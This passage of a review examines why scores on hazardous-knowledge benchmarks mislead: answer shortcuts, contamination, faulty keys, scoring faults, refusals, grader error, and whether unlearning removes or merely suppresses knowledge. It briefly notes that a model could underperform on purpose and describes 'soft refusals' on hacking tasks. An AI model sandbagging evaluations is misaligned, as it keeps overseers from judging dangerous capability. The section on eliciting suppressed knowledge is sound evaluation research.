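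Finally, the researchers asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it, which worked about as well as choosing an answer directly. They examined 43 ARC questions that Llama 2 70B answered correctly this way and for which its guessed question made sense with the options. In 42% of these cases, the guess had the same meaning as the original question. So some success without the question comes from working out what it was, but this cannot explain all of it. HellaSwag, where the choices-only scores were highest, pairs right answers written by people with wrong ones written by a model, and the difference in style may reveal the answer.

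Newer models seem much better at recovering the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examined the reasoning that models write out before answering. The models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, looked for patterns and guessed the question. Some also used shallow cues, such as picking the "messiest" number. When a model guessed the question and chose the right answer, its guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose a wrong answer. Shallow cues were more common in failures than in successes.

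This is good evidence that a choices-only score can overstate the role of shortcuts. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose its answer, even though the reasoning passed three standard checks. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some models had seen the questions before and recalled them from the options.

For the same reason, *BenchMarker*, the later audit by Balepur and a different group of colleagues, does not count a shortcut if the models also guess the right question. This rule can miss real shortcuts and flag false ones. From the four sourdough options, a model could easily work out that the question is about chilling dough and still choose C because it is the longest. The tool would find no shortcut. Another model might reject A because it knows that refrigeration doesn't kill yeast, but guess a slightly different question. The tool would then flag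 a shortcut even though the model had used relevant knowledge.

The apparent size of the problem depends heavily on the rule used to identify questions with shortcuts. On WMDP, the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 30 points higher on the removed questions than on the rest. In *BenchMarker*, ten models averaged 73% on questions flagged as having shortcuts and 77% on the others, with the twelve benchmarks weighted equally. Removing the flagged questions did not change the models' ranking. The flagged questions may be harder in other respects, which would hide some of the benefit of shortcuts.

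For WMDP, the longest-option rule is more convincing evidence than either kind of test with models, because its 46% score cannot come from knowledge. The score shows that option length is a useful cue to the right answer, but not how often models follow it.

### Prior exposure to the questions

A model may also do well because its training data included the test, a problem known as contamination. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that contamination is the main reason models can answer without seeing the question. They tested 17 open models on six general benchmarks, showing them only the answer options. Shuffling the options barely changed the scores, so a preference for certain positions was not the cause. Replacing the wrong options with wrong options from other questions changed the scores much more. On MMLU, Qwen2-72B's score fell from 48.8% to 35.3%.

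Cao and colleagues took this as a sign that models had memorized particular sets of options. But replacing the options would also stop a model from reconstructing the question or spotting the odd one out. The 35.3% score is still above chance, so something about the right answers alone seems to have helped.

Their stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they deliberately trained Llama 2 7B on questions from 15 MMLU subjects and left out 15 others. Its choices-only score rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on the seen subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% on the unseen ones. The rise of almost nine points on unseen subjects suggests that the model also learned something general about how people write such questions, but most of the gain on the seen subjects was specific to them. The experiment shows that exposure can produce very high choices-only scores, but it does not show that exposure produced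 the scores of models whose training data is private.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector from the choices-only test. It shuffles the options four times and flags a question as contaminated if the model picks the original answer at least twice. They tested it on a model trained on 5,000 HellaSwag questions, mixing those questions with 5,000 unseen MMLU questions. The detector caught 85% of the HellaSwag questions, and 76% of the questions it flagged were from HellaSwag. The test included no HellaSwag questions left out of training, so part of this success may reflect the model learning HellaSwag's style. The detector would also flag any question that a model can reliably reconstruct, even if the model had never seen it.

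Exposure to the test is unlikely to be the main explanation for the choices-only scores on WMDP's biology questions. Llama 3.3 had the highest such score of the three models in the audit, but its developer gives its knowledge cutoff as December 2023, and WMDP appeared in March 2024. Its training data may still have included the scientific papers behind the questions, which could help it recognize a true statement among false ones even if the test itself was not in the data.

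Models trained later could well have seen the questions themselves. Researchers could check this with WMDP's 122 private biology questions, since a model that had memorized the public questions should do noticeably worse on the private ones. With only 122 private questions, however, a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

The effect of exposure on scores varies a good deal in practice. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues searched the web for benchmark questions and found 45% of their MMLU sample. Ten models averaged 85% on the questions found online and 75% on the rest. But on eight of the twelve benchmarks studied, models did slightly worse on the questions found online. The search tool agreed with human labels only 71% of the time, and a question's presence online doesn't prove that a developer trained on it. Finding a test question online is therefore a reason to check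 for inflated scores, but it gives little indication of how inflated they are.

### Tests on biological sequences

Some biological AI models learn from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. In a typical test, a model might have to predict whether a stretch of DNA helps switch a gene on. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that some sequence tests may overstate capability because a model can solve them using only simple features, such as the sequence's length or its proportions of the four DNA letters. It recommends checking whether a model's performance collapses once evaluators control for these features.

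In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) made this kind of comparison on 57 general genomics tasks. They counted how often each of the 4,096 possible six-letter DNA strings occurs in each sequence, trained a simple classifier on the counts, and compared it with classifiers trained on the internal representations of five DNA models. They also tested whether adding a model's representation to the counts improved the result.

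| DNA model | Tasks where counts alone beat the model | Tasks where adding the model to the counts helped |
|---|---|---|
| Evo2-1B | 52 of 57 | 8 of 57 |
| DNABERT-2 | 44 of 57 | 18 of 57 |
| HyenaDNA | 40 of 57 | 18 of 57 |
| Caduceus-Ph | 26 of 57 | 35 of 57 |
| NTv3-650M | 13 of 57 | 46 of 57 |

On most of these tasks, a respectable score from Evo2-1B would be no evidence that it had learned anything beyond which short strings are common. NTv3, however, was evidently using the order of the letters over longer stretches. When Civale and colleagues rearranged the sequences without changing any of the six-letter counts, NTv3's performance fell by 0.143 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.024 for DNABERT-2. The usefulness of a test can therefore vary greatly between models.

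None of the 57 tasks is a hazardous-knowledge test. Civale and colleagues also did not train the models further on each task, so models that did poorly might do better after such training.

*The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) found a similar result in a narrower experiment, which tested whether five DNA models could recognize when one part of a regulatory sequence compensates for another that is broken. Only HyenaDNA scored significantly above chance, but no model, including HyenaDNA, could distinguish a compensating part in its proper position from a scrambled one. HyenaDNA had responded to a high share of the letters A and T, which happened to accompany compensation in the test sequences.

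Similar sequences can also raise scores. If researchers randomly divide virus sequences into a training set and a test set, near-copies can end up in both, and a model can succeed by recognizing a close relative. To prevent this, *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divided 58,314 virus sequences so that no genus (a group of related species) appeared in both sets. In a second version, it tested models only on viruses discovered later than those in the training set. It evaluated 66 models and reports sharp drops in performance under these conditions. Some of the drop must reflect a harder task, since classifying an unfamiliar group of viruses takes more skill. Still, an evaluator would learn little from a random division about how a model would handle a new virus.

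### How audits go wrong

An audit can introduce its own errors. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented five kinds of error they made while auditing five safety benchmarks with two small open models. They changed each question slightly and checked whether the models' scores changed only when they should.

In one case, the researchers changed the labels on the answer options, but the change never reached the scoring program, so every "changed" prompt for TruthfulQA and for BBQ, a test of social bias, was identical to the original. Such a mistake makes a benchmark look perfectly robust. A check missed the error because it covered a different part of the code, where almost all the prompts had changed as intended.

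Another error came from the program that extracted answers from the models' replies. For one model on TruthfulQA, it found an answer in only 44% of replies and marked the rest wrong. Changes in the model's phrasing therefore looked like changes in its knowledge. The researchers also found software that always listed TruthfulQA's correct answers first, which would raise the score of any model that favors early options.

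The remaining errors were statistical or conceptual. An early version of the analysis treated each question and its altered copy as unrelated, which made the results look less certain than they were. The main measure also gave higher scores to benchmarks where changing a question's meaning changed a model's answers. That is appropriate for TruthfulQA, but on BBQ a fair model should give the same answer whichever social group the question mentions.

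None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six of the final checks, but none could have, because the researchers had not yet implemented two of them. The result is therefore not a failure rate for audits.

The same mistakes could affect a choices-only test. If the scoring program marks replies it cannot read as wrong, the measured guess rate will be too low, and an evaluator who relies on it will credit the model with too much knowledge. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues avoided this by scoring an unreadable reply at 25%, the same as a blind guess. Cao and colleagues left out chat models because these may have learned to reject a prompt that contains no question. If the right answer were always in the same position, a model that tends to choose that position would instead have too high a guess rate and look less knowledgeable than it is.

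Repairs can add errors too, as happened with MMLU-Pro. In *BenchMarker*, three language models rewrote TruthfulQA questions to correct writing errors, and between 56% and 68% of the rewritten questions had a new error. Li, Fan and Zhuang introduced one of their own bugs while fixing another. Their revised program checked only the few words the model rated most likely to come next and treated any other answer as impossible, so some of the measured effects fell to exactly zero. They found the cause only when they inspected the underlying probabilities after rerunning the test.

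## Evidence that faulty questions and scoring lower scores

A model that knows an answer can still receive no credit if the answer key is wrong, the scoring program cannot read the reply, or the model declines to answer. The large audits of answer keys cover general tests, while most of what is known about formatting and refusals on hazardous-knowledge tests comes from two developers' reports on their own models.

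### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

If the answer key for the sourdough question wrongly listed A, an answer based on a correct understanding of fermentation would be marked wrong, and one based on the mistaken belief that cold kills yeast would be marked right.

The most extreme measured case is the virology section of MMLU, an old benchmark. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each of the test's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of questions were faulty across the whole test, but 57% were faulty in virology. A third of the virology questions had a wrong answer key, 14% were unclear and 4% had more than one right answer. Many of the questions with wrong keys were easy, so the researchers suspected mistakes in copying from the source textbook.

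The ten models compared scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the sound ones. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 57% to 93%. After correcting for blind guessing, an evaluator would conclude from the first score that the model knew 43% of the answers, and from the second that it knew 91%.

Llama's rise from 16th place to a tie for first is less impressive than it looks, because with only 43 sound questions, each answer is worth more than two percentage points.

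A wrong answer key can also raise a score. In professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues took this as possible evidence that the models had memorized MMLU, including its mistakes.

Harder tests have had similar problems. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a general test of 2,500 very difficult questions. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's biology and chemistry questions against published research. About 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to fully check its accuracy. Scale AI, which helped create the test, later did its own check and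 estimated the error rate at 18%. The estimates may differ partly because of what each check counted as misleading.

Selecting questions for difficulty may make wrong answer keys more common. If question writers keep only the questions that current models get wrong, they will keep many with wrong keys, because a model that answers those correctly is marked wrong.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tried to repair all of HLE. Experts approved 668 questions unchanged and corrected 1,143, using two independent teams and a final reviewer, but could not settle the remaining 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the repaired test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Together these figures suggest that roughly a quarter of the questions compared had such errors.

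The gain may be somewhat too large. The reviewers had leading models attempt each question eight times and used the results to flag suspicious questions. This readily finds answer keys that marked the models' correct answers wrong, but it can miss wrong keys that matched the models' mistakes. Clearer wording may also have made some corrected questions easier.

An audit of BixBench, a set of 205 data-analysis tasks in biology, shows that a flawed question does not always lower a score. DeepAutonomy's *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) gives several reasons why answers differed from the answer key: vague questions, reference analyses that did not match the question, changes in software or databases, faulty data files and ordinary mistakes by the AI system. In one task, a file labeled as the zebra finch's chromosome lengths was identical to the jackdaw's. In another, the answer depended on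 whether one counted genes or spreadsheet rows, and a gene could fill several rows.

DeepAutonomy revised 67 of the 205 questions. Yet its system, running on Kimi K2.6, had missed only 36 questions on the original test. The system must therefore have matched the key on many questions that the company later revised, presumably by making the same unstated choices as the question writers. DeepAutonomy also had an interest in the outcome, since it ranks its system on BixBench and used that system to do much of the audit. After the revision, the system answered 46 of the 67 correctly with GPT-5.5. Measuring how much the flaws had lowered its score would also require the same setup's score on the original wording.

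None of these audits covers WMDP or the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). MMLU's error rate in virology is a poor guide to WMDP's, because experts wrote and checked WMDP's questions. Model scores also put a rough limit on WMDP's error rate. Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% on the biology part in Meta's tests, so gaps in its knowledge and faulty questions together account for the other 14% or so. The model could have matched a few wrong answers in the key through a shortcut or memorization, but the key's error rate cannot be nearly as high as that of MMLU's virology questions.

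VCT offers no such reassurance, because the best text-only score in Reflection AI's comparison of 13 models was 56.4%. Faulty questions, real ignorance, or both could explain the missed points. VCT shrank from 322 questions at release to 279 in the July 2026 version, but its text-only part grew from 101 to 107, so SecureBio did not simply delete faulty questions. Scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable.

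Rechecking every question takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with those where strong models confidently agree on an answer that differs from the key. Zhai and colleagues found that the models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or answer. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the questions that models got right. Otherwise they will find mostly the errors that lowered scores, and each round of corrections will push scores up.

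### Answers that the program cannot read

Reflection found a formatting fault while testing its Beam model on VCT and two similar tests from SecureBio, one on molecular biology and one on human pathogens. The testing software's instructions were to write the word "answer" followed by a placeholder for the chosen letters, and the placeholder began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign into their replies, which caused the scoring program to treat a clear choice as missing. Reflection removed the sign before scoring for every model, so that the fix would not favor its own.

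Llama 4 Maverick and Meta's Code World Model occasionally wrote multiple-choice answers in the wrong format, so Meta used another language model to extract the chosen option.

Neither case shows how much a score can fall if nobody notices the problem, but a general test gives some idea. In the audit by Li, Fan and Zhuang, the program found an answer in only 44% of one model's replies to TruthfulQA. If the unreadable replies are as accurate as the rest, a model that would have scored 60% gets 54% when the program cannot read one reply in ten, and 26% when it can read only 44% of replies.

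This is the easiest fault to repair, because the replies still exist. An evaluator can read a few dozen replies marked as having no answer, correct the program and rescore the whole set without rerunning the model. Using a language model to extract answers carries a small risk of inflating scores, since it may supply a choice that the tested model never made. Evaluators can check for this by comparing some of the extracted answers with the original replies.

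Evaluators also have to decide how to score replies that are cut off before the answer. Reflection gave them no credit on the knowledge tests, but on a DNA-design task where models worked with software tools, it left out attempts that ran out of time. Beam succeeded in 23 of its 28 completed attempts at that task, or 82%. Counting its two timeouts as failures would have lowered this to 77%. Either rule is defensible, but giving no credit can understate what a model could do with more time, while leaving out unfinished attempts can overstate how reliably it finishes.

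### Refusals marked as errors

A refusal gives no information about whether the model knew the answer. Most scoring rules nevertheless count it as wrong.

World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test, has 96 questions about research scenarios that models answer in their own words. Beam scored 37.9% on it and refused 4.9% of the time. Reflection ran the test three times, so these percentages correspond to 109 right answers and 14 refusals in 288 attempts. If Beam had tried to answer all 14 times instead of refusing, its score would have been between 37.9% (none correct) and 42.7% (all correct). Leaving out the refusals gives 39.8%, but using that figure to estimate what Beam would have scored means guessing that it would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others.

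Leaving out refusals also means that models are no longer scored on the same questions. Suppose two models could each answer 40 of 100 baking questions correctly. The first answers everything and scores 40%. If the second refuses ten questions that it would have got wrong, its score without refusals is 40 out of 90, or 44%. If it refuses ten that it would have got right, its score is 30 out of 90, or 33%. The second model can therefore score higher or lower than the first, even though both could answer the same number of questions correctly. Beam moved from eighth place to sixth when Reflection left out refusals, and Reflection cautions that the scores without refusals may reflect different subsets of questions.

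Comparing models only on the questions that none of them refused would be fairer, but those questions are probably the least sensitive, so the comparison would measure little of the knowledge that matters most. For a decision about one model, reporting the range, here 37.9% to 42.7%, is more useful. A developer can also test a version of the model from before its safety training.

Explicit refusals appear to lower scores only slightly on most hazardous-knowledge tests. Meta counted refusals by four open models and found none on VCT or on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and human pathogens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of WMDP's biology questions and 1.7% of its chemistry questions. On Meta's private test of practical biology knowledge, based on workflows relevant to planning an attack, the same model refused 3.8% of the single-answer questions and 3.3% of the others. Even if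 it had answered every refused question correctly, its single-answer score would have risen only from 76.5% to about 80%, which is within the margin of error.

These rates are low partly because the tests avoid openly dangerous questions. On *BioTIER*, which measures whether a model responds to high-risk biology requests rather than what it knows, Beam refused 64.6% of the time. BioTIER defines refusal more broadly, counting replies that offer only general background. Still, if a knowledge test used requests of that kind and marked refusals as errors, Beam would lose most of its marks regardless of what it knew.

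Refusal counts can also miss cases where a model holds back without openly refusing. On hacking exercises, gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a strategy in general terms but did not carry it out. Meta called these possible "soft refusals" and thought they might have contributed to the model's score of zero on the hardest exercises. The model still solved more exercises overall than the other three models. Distinguishing reluctance from inability in such cases requires having a person read the transcripts or testing the same skill on a harmless subject.

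MMLU may contain a much larger loss of this kind. In Gema and colleagues' comparison, one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37% on all the human sexuality questions, according to an outside leaderboard, and 94% on the sound ones. Faulty questions cannot explain that gap, because about 60% would have to be faulty, and the researchers do not list the subject among those where more than a tenth of questions were. A likelier cause is that the leaderboard's run blocked or could not read many of the replies. GPT-4's score on the same subject fell from 91% to 43%, which also suggests that the runs differed. The virology result is more reliable, because all ten models' scores rose by similar amounts.

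### All-or-nothing scoring

Because VCT gives no partial credit, one misjudged statement costs the whole question. Suppose a question has six statements, and a model judges each correctly 90% of the time, with its errors independent of one another. It gets the whole question right with a probability of 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%. A model that guesses on every statement succeeds about once in 64 tries. The number of statements matters a great deal:

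| Accuracy on each statement | 4 statements | 6 statements | 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 6% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 41% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 81% | 74% | 60% |

The format therefore removes nearly all lucky guesses, and with them most of the benefit of shortcuts, but it also removes credit for partial knowledge. A model that reliably judges five of the six statements correctly and guesses on the other gets the question right half the time, and if it has to guess on two, that falls to a quarter.

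This format also makes modest differences look large. Reflection reports that Beam scored 52% on VCT's text-only questions and human experts 21%. If every question had six statements and errors were independent, those scores would correspond to judging about 90% and 77% of statements correctly. Real errors are probably not independent, because someone who misunderstands an experiment will misjudge several statements about it. Clustered errors leave more questions entirely right for the same accuracy on each statement. A model that judged 90% of statements correctly would get 90% of the questions right if all its errors fell on the same few questions. An evaluator therefore cannot calculate the accuracy on each statement from the final score alone.

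Wrong labels in the answer key also affect a larger share of questions than of statements. If 2% of the statements were mislabeled at random, about 11% of six-statement questions would contain at least one error, and a model that knew everything would be marked wrong on all of those questions. The error rate for VCT is unknown, but multi-statement questions need more careful checking than questions with a single right option.

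Whether the strict rule understates capability depends on the task. A model that identifies five of the six possible causes of a collapsed loaf might still be useful to a baker. But if one wrong step ruins a procedure, getting five of six steps right may be useless. Strict scoring is fair for comparing models with experts who took the test under the same rule, as long as readers don't take a score of 52% to mean that a model knows half of the material.

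The effect is hard to isolate on hazardous-knowledge tests because Meta used different questions for its two formats. The clearest evidence is still from MMLU, where GPT-4o's score fell 25 points when Zhao and colleagues changed only the format. Reporting the share of statements judged correctly alongside the strict score would isolate the effect with almost no extra work, since the evaluator already has the answers.

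### Scoring without reasoning

To test Beam on WMDP's chemistry part, Reflection followed WMDP's original setup and took the most probable letter as the answer. The model wrote nothing, so it had no chance to work through a question before answering.

Requiring a model to answer immediately with a letter suits questions that need only recall. It works less well for questions that need calculation, such as how much water to add to 500 grams of flour for a dough with 70% as much water as flour. A person who had to answer before multiplying might well be wrong, and so might a model that can easily work out 350 grams in writing. Starting with a letter is also unfamiliar to models trained to reason at length before answering.

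The method always yields an answer, so refusals and unreadable replies don't lower the score. For gpt-oss-120b, which refused 1.7% of the chemistry questions in Meta's tests, that could raise the score by a point or two. Overall, the method could therefore raise or lower scores, though a lower score seems more likely for a model that normally reasons before answering.

Beam scored 62.4% on this chemistry test, below the 64.7% that GPT-4 scored in the 2024 WMDP paper. Reflection described Beam's result as limited capability and used it in rating the model's chemical risk. On the biology tests, by contrast, Reflection used the highest reasoning setting and allowed Beam up to 65,536 tokens of output. Beam came first of 13 models on human pathogens, with 61%, and tied for third on VCT.

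Beam may simply know less chemistry than biology. Scoring by letter also does not always produce low scores, since GLM-5.3 reached 78.2% in the same comparison, higher than any of the four models that Meta tested with written answers. But Reflection obtained Beam's reassuringly low 62.4% with a method that prevented the model from reasoning. A direct check would run Beam on the same 408 questions with both letter scoring and written answers. Comparing different models across the two companies' reports cannot replace that check, because the models differ in what they know as well as in how the companies tested them.

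Smaller prompting choices also affect scores. Meta tested its Code World Model with five different sets of standing instructions and with none. The gap between the best and worst scores was 3.5 points on SecureBio's molecular biology test, 3.8 on VCT and 5.1 on the human pathogens test. Elaborate instructions did not help much. A prompt that told the model to act as an expert virologist and brainstorm produced the lowest VCT score, 20.2%. No instructions and a single line about working step by step tied for the highest, 24.0%.

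These tests have margins of error of six points or more, so some of that variation must be chance, and always reporting the best of six results will slightly overstate a model's ability. For an evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous capability, overstating it is safer than understating it.

### Errors by automated graders

Tests with written answers avoid the problems of answer options but need a grader. Experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use language models. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND project in which 11 models wrote instructions for common laboratory techniques and an automated grader scored them. In preliminary checks, the grader matched human experts who used the same scoring guides. The researchers wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions,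 and they had trouble writing guides that dealt well with clarity and the order of steps. A flawed guide could lead both the grader and the experts to the same wrong score, so their agreement doesn't show that the guides were sound.

Reflection graded answers to World-Class Biology with a jury of three models and counted an answer as correct if at least two approved it. Each juror had a reference explanation and a list of what a good answer should contain. Voting reduces errors if the jurors make different mistakes. If each juror independently rejects 10% of correct answers, the jury rejects only 2.8%. But if all three reject the same correct answers, for example because the list omits a valid solution, the jury still rejects 10%. The jurors were also versions of models that Reflection was testing, so a juror may have favored answers in its own style.

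Grader errors can raise scores as well as lower them. If a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly will score 74%, but one that answers 35% correctly will score 38%. The second model's score rises because it gives more wrong answers than correct ones, so more of its answers are wrongly accepted than wrongly rejected. With error rates like these, Beam's 37.9% on World-Class Biology would be slightly too high. Scores would be too low only for models that answer more than half the questions correctly.

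Programs that check answers against fixed rules tend to err by rejecting correct answers when a question has several valid solutions. DeepAutonomy reviewed by hand 91 answers from a general test of work with DNA sequences. Many of the questions asked for a sequence with certain properties. The reviewers accepted 63 answers, including 18 of 19 to one type of design question but only one of seven to another. They concluded that comparing each answer with a single reference underestimates performance. However, the company's system scored about two to four points lower under its revised grading rules than in its main results, so either the new rules also removed some credit or the two sets of scores came from different runs.

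The best protection against grading errors is to have experts mark two random samples, one of answers the grader accepted and one of answers it rejected. The two error rates can then go into the formula for guessing and losses, with wrongly accepted answers included in g and wrongly rejected ones in s. A single rate of agreement between the grader and experts is not enough, because it combines errors that raise the score with errors that lower it.

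## Low scores after hazardous knowledge has been removed or suppressed

Developers who try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model hope its test score will fall to the level of guessing. A score that low could mean that the model never learned the material, that it learned the material but no longer expresses it, or that it lost the ability to answer questions in the test's format.

Suppose three models each score 25% on a four-option baking test. The first never saw a recipe in training. The second learned to bake, but later training made it answer at random whenever a question mentions flour. The third was damaged so badly that it can't answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. A user who finds another way to ask might still get good baking advice from the second model, and perhaps from the third. A model could also underperform on purpose, and no one could tell from its score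 alone.

The formula for guesses and losses shows why the score can't separate ignorance from suppression. If a model chooses at random among four options even when it knows the answer, it loses three known answers in four. The loss rate s is then 0.75 and the guess rate g is 0.25, so

S = 0.25k + 0.25(1 − k) = 0.25

The share of answers the model knows, k, has dropped out. A model that knows everything and one that knows nothing both score 25%.

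### How filtering, unlearning and circuit breaking work

Filtering happens before training. For *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers compiled 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous biology and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. For the last stage of training, a weaker version used a small language model to recheck the flagged documents and keep those that looked harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The main drawback of filtering is that a developer can't apply it to a model that already exists.

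Unlearning changes a finished model. Most methods adjust the model to minimize a sum of two terms:

(forgetting loss) + λ × (retention loss)

The first term is low when the model no longer handles the hazardous text as it used to, and the second is low when it still does well on other text. The weight λ balances them, so the same method can give very different results with different values of λ.

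*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve unlearning methods into three families. The first pushes the model's predictions on hazardous text away from the original ones, as negative preference optimization (NPO) does. The second scrambles the internal representations that such text produces, and its best-known member is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed alongside WMDP. The third trains the model to decline to answer or to say it doesn't know.

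Circuit breaking also changes a model's internal representations. It trains small additions to the model so that hazardous text produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before, while activity on harmless text stays the same. Fan and colleagues group it with RMU.

### How the test format changed the ranking

*Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking in models with 6.9 billion parameters. Neither safeguard came out ahead on every test:

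| Test of hazardous biology | Filtered models | Circuit-broken models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, cleaned subset | Above chance | Slightly lower than filtered |
| Each answer scored separately (cloze) | At chance | Slightly higher than filtered |
| After further training on unrelated text | No change | Safeguard soon failed |
| With the answer supplied in the prompt | Answered well | Still answered poorly |

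Circuit breaking lowered scores more than filtering did on multiple-choice questions but less on the cloze format, so an evaluator who used only one format would have preferred a different method depending on which it was. This is probably because a filtered model can still read the answer options normally and choose among them using shortcuts and general biology. Circuit breaking disrupts the processing of anything that resembles hazardous biology, including the options. The circuit-broken model's lower multiple-choice score may therefore reflect disrupted reading more than missing knowledge.

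The test with unrelated text supports this explanation. Further training on general text from Wikipedia quickly restored the circuit-broken model's performance but did not improve the filtered models. The circuit-broken model can't have learned much about hazardous biology or taking tests from this text, or the filtered models would have improved too, so it must have kept most of the knowledge.

Users often train downloadable models further for ordinary purposes, which could unintentionally restore hazardous knowledge that had been removed or suppressed. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests an explanation based on small artificial networks. Erasing a concept often left their weights close to their earlier values, so later training on something else could move the weights back.

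For the last test in the table, the models answered 1,000 questions with and without a passage containing the answer. Filtered models did well with the passage, so a test of what they remember is a poor measure of what they could do with a search engine. Circuit-broken models did poorly even with the passage, so their low scores on this test can't be due to missing facts.

Filtering might also have lowered scores by removing exam-like documents along with biology content. The researchers tested this by giving the unfiltered model and one filtered model practice on general multiple-choice questions. On the cleaned subset, the unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. If unfamiliarity with the format had caused the gap, practice should have helped the filtered model more, but the gap stayed just under ten points. Both models probably had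 enough practice already, because their original training data included 28.6 million instruction-style documents, many of them multiple-choice.

The same check would be harder to interpret for a circuit-broken model. If its score rose after practice, the extra training might have taught it the format or brought back suppressed knowledge.

### Knowledge gone, score still above chance

When a model knows none of the answers, its score equals its guess rate. If it guesses by always choosing the longest option, it scores 46% on WMDP's biology section. An evaluator who corrected only for blind guessing would conclude that it still knew 28% of the answers.

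The model with the strong filter scored 39.9% on all the WMDP biology questions, 34.7% on the cleaned subset and about 25% in the cloze format. Corrected for blind guessing, these scores suggest that it knew 20%, 13% and none of the answers, respectively. On the full test, filtering seems to have cut the model's knowledge from 37% to 20%, but it may have removed nearly all of it.

The cloze result doesn't prove that the filtered model had no hazardous knowledge left, though, because a model with a little knowledge could easily score at chance. The format is hard even for models that know the material. The unfiltered model scored only 36.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 72.4% on the full multiple-choice test to 46.3% on the cloze version.

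An evaluator can avoid answer options by measuring how well a model predicts the next word in unseen text on the subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and filtered individual words and word fragments, rather than whole documents, from the training data. The effect grew with model size, and for their largest models, filtering slowed progress on medicine about 7,000-fold, measured in training computation.

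*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins, with a larger drop in larger models. Both results are good evidence that filtering can leave a real gap in knowledge. They may not extend to every unwanted behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

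If evaluators mistake shortcuts for remaining knowledge, they will think a safeguard is weaker than it is. A developer might then reject a filter that works, or filter out more of the harmless biology than necessary.

### Score at chance, knowledge still there

Understating a model's capability is more dangerous than overstating it because it can make an unsafe model look safe. Li and colleagues had some evidence that their unlearning method removed knowledge rather than suppressing it, because neither a simple readout of the model's internal states nor adversarial prompts recovered the knowledge. Later researchers tested more methods and often got a different result.

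Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, first asked unlearned models the WMDP questions directly. They then tried several kinds of prompt designed to bring out suppressed knowledge and kept the highest score. They also wrote 100 harmless questions on closely related biology. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Version of the model | WMDP biology, asked directly | WMDP biology, best elicitation | General knowledge (MMLU) | Related harmless biology |
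|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.1% | not tested | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| SimNPO (a simpler form of NPO) | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |

The two unlearned models scored similarly low on direct questions, but with better elicitation the SimNPO model recovered most of its original score, while the RMU model stayed near chance. Direct scores can also rank unlearning methods in the wrong order. On another model, Zephyr 7B, NPO scored lower than RMU on direct questions (25.3% against 31.7%) but higher with elicitation (51.7% against 36.4%).

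RMU's result on Llama is weaker evidence of removal than it appears, because the model may have been too damaged to answer. It also lost 20 points on MMLU and nearly three-quarters of its score on related harmless biology. In the cybersecurity version of the experiment, RMU left Llama with 23% on MMLU, no better than guessing, so its 26.6% on hazardous cybersecurity questions is not evidence that RMU removed that knowledge specifically.

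Zephyr is a better case for RMU. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.7% to 57.6%, so it could still take multiple-choice tests. However, its score on related harmless biology fell from 98% to 47%. The harmless questions are an imperfect check because a language model wrote them, no expert reviewed the biology ones, and the original Llama got every one right, so they may be easy or contain shortcuts of their own.

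Written answers can reveal damage that multiple-choice scores don't show. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model that had chosen the right option switched to the same wrong option after unlearning with either NPO or RMU. When asked for a written answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model produced an incoherent sentence.

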